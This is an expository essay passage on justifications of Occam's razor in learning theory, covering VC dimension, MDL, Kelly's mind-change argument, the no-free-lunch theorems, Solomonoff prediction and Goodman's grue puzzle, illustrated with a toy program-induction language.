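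Sterkenburg's own defence of the razor applies to sets of hypotheses instead of single ones. He measures the complexity of a set by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses in the set can label in every possible way. For example, the set of all rules of the form "true if x is above t" has a VC dimension of 1, because the rules can give any one number either label but can't make the smaller of two numbers true and the larger one false. The lower the VC dimension, the fewer examples a learner needs before its error on them is a reliable sign of its error on new inputs. This gives anyone who wants that reliability a reason to choose a simple set. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning would favour a set with one hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn, and Sterkenburg accepts that only knowledge of the subject can determine how far to simplify.

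VC dimension can disagree with other measures of simplicity. Rules of the form "true if sin(ax) is positive" have only one constant, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs for which every labelling is produced by some value of a. Description length handles this case better than counting constants does, since the code must also include the digits of a. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs, and by the Kraft inequality at least half of them need a value of a whose codeword has n bits or more.

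### A policy for a complicated world

For Rissanen and Grünwald, the aim of MDL is to find regularity in the data, and neither based it on a belief that the world is simple. Grünwald lists it as an advantage that the principle makes sense whether or not a true model exists. Message lengths can be compared regardless of what produced the data. In his 2007 textbook, he describes the preference for simple models as a strategy, which can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. He considers it clever even when the process behind the data is very complex. For example, ten noisy points from a high-degree polynomial may be too few to estimate its coefficients accurately, so a cubic may predict new points better than a polynomial of the correct degree.

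In the toy code, such a strategy lengthens the message by at most the one flag bit, because the sender can fall back on the table if no program shortens the message. If x + 3 is the right program, a hundred pairs take 786 fewer bits than they would with the table. The sender therefore doesn't need to believe that the saving is likely to have reason to try.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel to his earlier paper, bases a justification on the same kind of bet. He imagines a hundred sets of hypotheses, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. One learner minimises errors over the largest set. Another minimises errors plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smallest set containing the hypothesis. If the best hypothesis is in the 25th set, the second learner's margin of error is about half the first's. If it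 is only in the 100th, the second learner's margin is 2 or 3 per cent larger by his formula.

The second learner's result also usually shows whether the researcher ordered the hypothesis sets well. A low error with a hypothesis from a small set is a good sign. If the learner has to go far down the list to find a hypothesis that fits, the researcher probably ordered the sets badly and should start again. Similarly, if the table in the toy language were still shorter than every program after 50 pairs, a user could conclude that the language was a poor choice or that the outputs have no rule.

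These arguments support a policy under fairly mild assumptions, but they don't make it best everywhere. Sterkenburg discusses how Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared learning with and without a complexity penalty in 2022. According to their bounds, learning with the penalty needs fewer examples if the truth lies in the simple set, but more if it lies in the complex set. Two-part MDL can also keep choosing a poor rule forever when no candidate is right, as in the example with endless yes-or-no features. A code length still has a clear meaning without a true model, but that doesn't guarantee good predictions.

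### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, defends simplicity without relying on prediction errors. He considers learners that are certain to reach the truth eventually, and counts how often they give a false answer, how often they change their answer, and how late those changes come. He proves that a learner minimises all three in the worst case only by always choosing the simplest theory that fits and keeping it for as long as it remains the simplest.

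The argument can be seen in Poland and Hutter's example, in which one candidate prints 1s forever and the others switch to 0s at different points. A learner who answers "1s forever" until a 0 appears changes the answer at most once, because the first 0 reveals which candidate is right. Another learner might start by betting that the 0s begin at the sixth symbol. If that symbol is a 1, this learner must drop the bet and at some point switch to "1s forever", in case that is the truth, then change again if a 0 appears. Starting with the more complicated answer therefore risks at least two changes instead of one.

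In Kelly's theory, the structure of the question determines which answer is simplest, whereas in MDL the code does. All the candidates in this example have codewords of the same length, so they are equally simple under MDL. Another code could give "1s forever" the longest codeword. Kelly's proof therefore applies to MDL only if the code reflects the structure of the question.

The theorem also concerns the whole process of reaching the truth. It doesn't give the probability that the current answer is right, which is what someone with three examples wants to know. In *Occam's Razor*, a page in his online notebooks, Shalizi is sympathetic to the approach but finds its theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. He expects researchers can fix this.

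### If every world were equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general argument for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including the rule that tomorrow will be the opposite of today.

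In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines two scientists who choose between the same learning algorithms in different ways. He argues from his theorems that nobody has a reason in advance to prefer either scientist's hypothesis.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the toy setting, every function from the 256 inputs to the 256 outputs would have the same probability. Whatever examples one had seen, the output for a new input would then be equally likely to be any of the 256 values. This assumption also corresponds to a code. Every function gets a codeword of 2,048 bits, the length of a complete list of its outputs, so no function is simpler than another.

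A little doubt about this assumption is enough to make learning possible. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the outputs are random in this way, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that one of the 1,331 toy programs of 14 bits or fewer produced them, with each program equally likely. Six of these programs turn 3 into 6, and random outputs would match the pair (3, 6) once in 256 times, so seeing this pair hardly changes the 1 per cent. Only two of the programs, "+ x 3" and "+ 3 x", also fit (10, 13) and (20, 23), but random outputs would match all three pairs only once in 16.8 million times. After all three pairs, the probability that one of the programs produced the outputs is more than 99 per cent.

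Even if an accidental fit is extremely unlikely, someone who is certain that the outputs are random will still call it an accident. To conclude that the program is probably right, one has to give short programs some probability before seeing the examples. The more examples there are, the smaller that probability can be.

A weaker version of the no-free-lunch result doesn't depend on equal probabilities. For any fixed procedure that takes only data, there is a situation in which it fails and another procedure succeeds. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof for predicting 0s and 1s, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each symbol is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the predictor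 never learns it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this result and argue that many learning methods were never meant to work from data alone. These methods take a second input, a model of what the user is willing to assume, and a theorem can show that they do well relative to that model. MDL is one of these methods, with the code as its second input. Its justification is therefore conditional on the code. If the code suits the task, the shortest message is a good guide.

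### Does Solomonoff's mixture justify the razor?

Solomonoff's mixture of all programs gives more weight to shorter ones, and its predictions converge to the truth for every computable source. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this convergence doesn't justify Occam's razor, the preference for shorter programs. A mixture converges whenever it gives the true source any weight above zero, even if the weights favour long programs over short ones. The convergence result also assumes that the source is computable, so it would be circular to present it as independent support for that assumption.

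A later theorem by Sterkenburg further weakens the link to simplicity. He proved that any computable choice of positive weights over the sources the theory covers gives the same predictor as weighting by program length on some universal computer. Someone who strongly prefers programs that most of us would call complicated can therefore choose a computer that lets them describe this as a preference for short programs.

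The weights do affect how quickly the mixture learns, because the limit on its total error grows with the length of the true program. Favoring short programs therefore helps if the true program is short on the chosen computer, but the argument was supposed to establish that it is short.

### A language in which the odd rule is shorter

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle that shows how much the choice of language matters. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

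Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a person starts with. An English speaker has to mention a date to define "grue". But Goodman also defined "bleen", which means blue if someone examines the object before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", which means grue if someone examines the object before the date and bleen otherwise.

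The same thing can happen in the toy language, where the extra symbol "plus3" made x + 3 shorter. Suppose "plus3" is replaced with "switch3", which adds 3 to inputs below 32 and 100 to all others. With five symbols at 2.32 bits each, "switch3 x" takes 4.64 bits and "+ x 3" takes 14.97. Both programs fit (3, 6), (10, 13) and (20, 23). The "switch3" program is 10.3 bits shorter, which makes it 1,280 times as probable, but for the input 40 it gives 140 instead of 43.

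The fact that "switch3" depends on the number 32 isn't enough to show that it is unnatural, because which functions have to mention 32 depends on the symbols one starts with. Its mirror image, "switch100", adds 100 to inputs below 32 and 3 to all others. Someone who starts with these two symbols has to describe ordinary addition of 3 as "switch3 below 32, and switch100 from there on".

If inputs are drawn at random from 0 to 255, the examples would soon expose the odd program, because seven in eight inputs are 32 or above. The Occam bound therefore holds in this language as in the ordinary one. But a user who types only small numbers will never expose the program. Goodman's version is harder still. Emeralds examined before the date can't be a random sample of those first examined after it, so the bound doesn't apply.

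### Choosing a language when examples are few

A common reply to the charge of arbitrariness is to fix the language before seeing the data. This stops people from tailoring the language to the examples, but doesn't help them choose one. The guarantees for MDL require the language to be fixed in advance, and they hold for any language fixed this way, including one with "switch3".

Others appeal to the invariance theorem, under which description lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant. That constant can outweigh the evidence from a few examples, and Grünwald concedes that the choice of hypothesis may then depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

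More data may not help either. As long as all inputs are below 32, x + 3 and the odd rule make the same predictions, so they encode the outputs in the same number of bits. The 10.3-bit difference between them is the same after a thousand such examples as after one. The theorem limits the size of the constant, but when two programs agree on all the data, the choice between them depends on the constant.

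Supporters of Solomonoff's theory have a stronger version of this reply, because the predictions of different universal mixtures converge if the data come from a computable source. But nobody can compute those mixtures, so people would have to use approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that computable approximations don't always converge. A defender therefore can't answer the charge of arbitrariness with convergence while also answering the charge of uncomputability with approximation.

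The remaining option is to accept the code as a subjective prior. On the view that Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rational people must have consistent degrees of belief and update them on evidence, but they can start from different priors. A program's length then expresses how plausible the user finds it. This is the most accurate description of what happens with three examples, when a different prior can reverse the result. However, it provides no justification that would convince someone who starts from a very different prior.

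A subjective prior can rest on more than taste, because a language can build up a record over many tasks. Whenever the right program adds 3 to inputs on both sides of 32, a language with "plus3" describes it in 10.3 fewer bits than one with "switch3". After a few such tasks, the total description length is clearly shorter with "plus3". Goodman's own solution was similar, in that he preferred terms people had already used successfully in predictions. Such a record is evidence about the language, but it can't rule out a symbol that behaves differently only on inputs nobody has tried.

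The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject. In his view, short descriptions are a guide to the truth only if somebody has chosen the language so that true hypotheses come out short. Sterkenburg considers this too sweeping as a general account of learning, since penalizing complexity can be a sensible policy for someone who doesn't know whether the ordering of hypotheses fits the subject.

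For program induction from a handful of examples, Norton's account seems close to right. The "true" program is usually the one a person had in mind, and people tend to think of things they can say briefly in their own terms, such as "add 3" or "put the day first". A language built from those terms will often make the intended program short. This argument depends on how people think up tasks, so it gives no reason to favor a program for being short in a language that nobody would use to describe a task.
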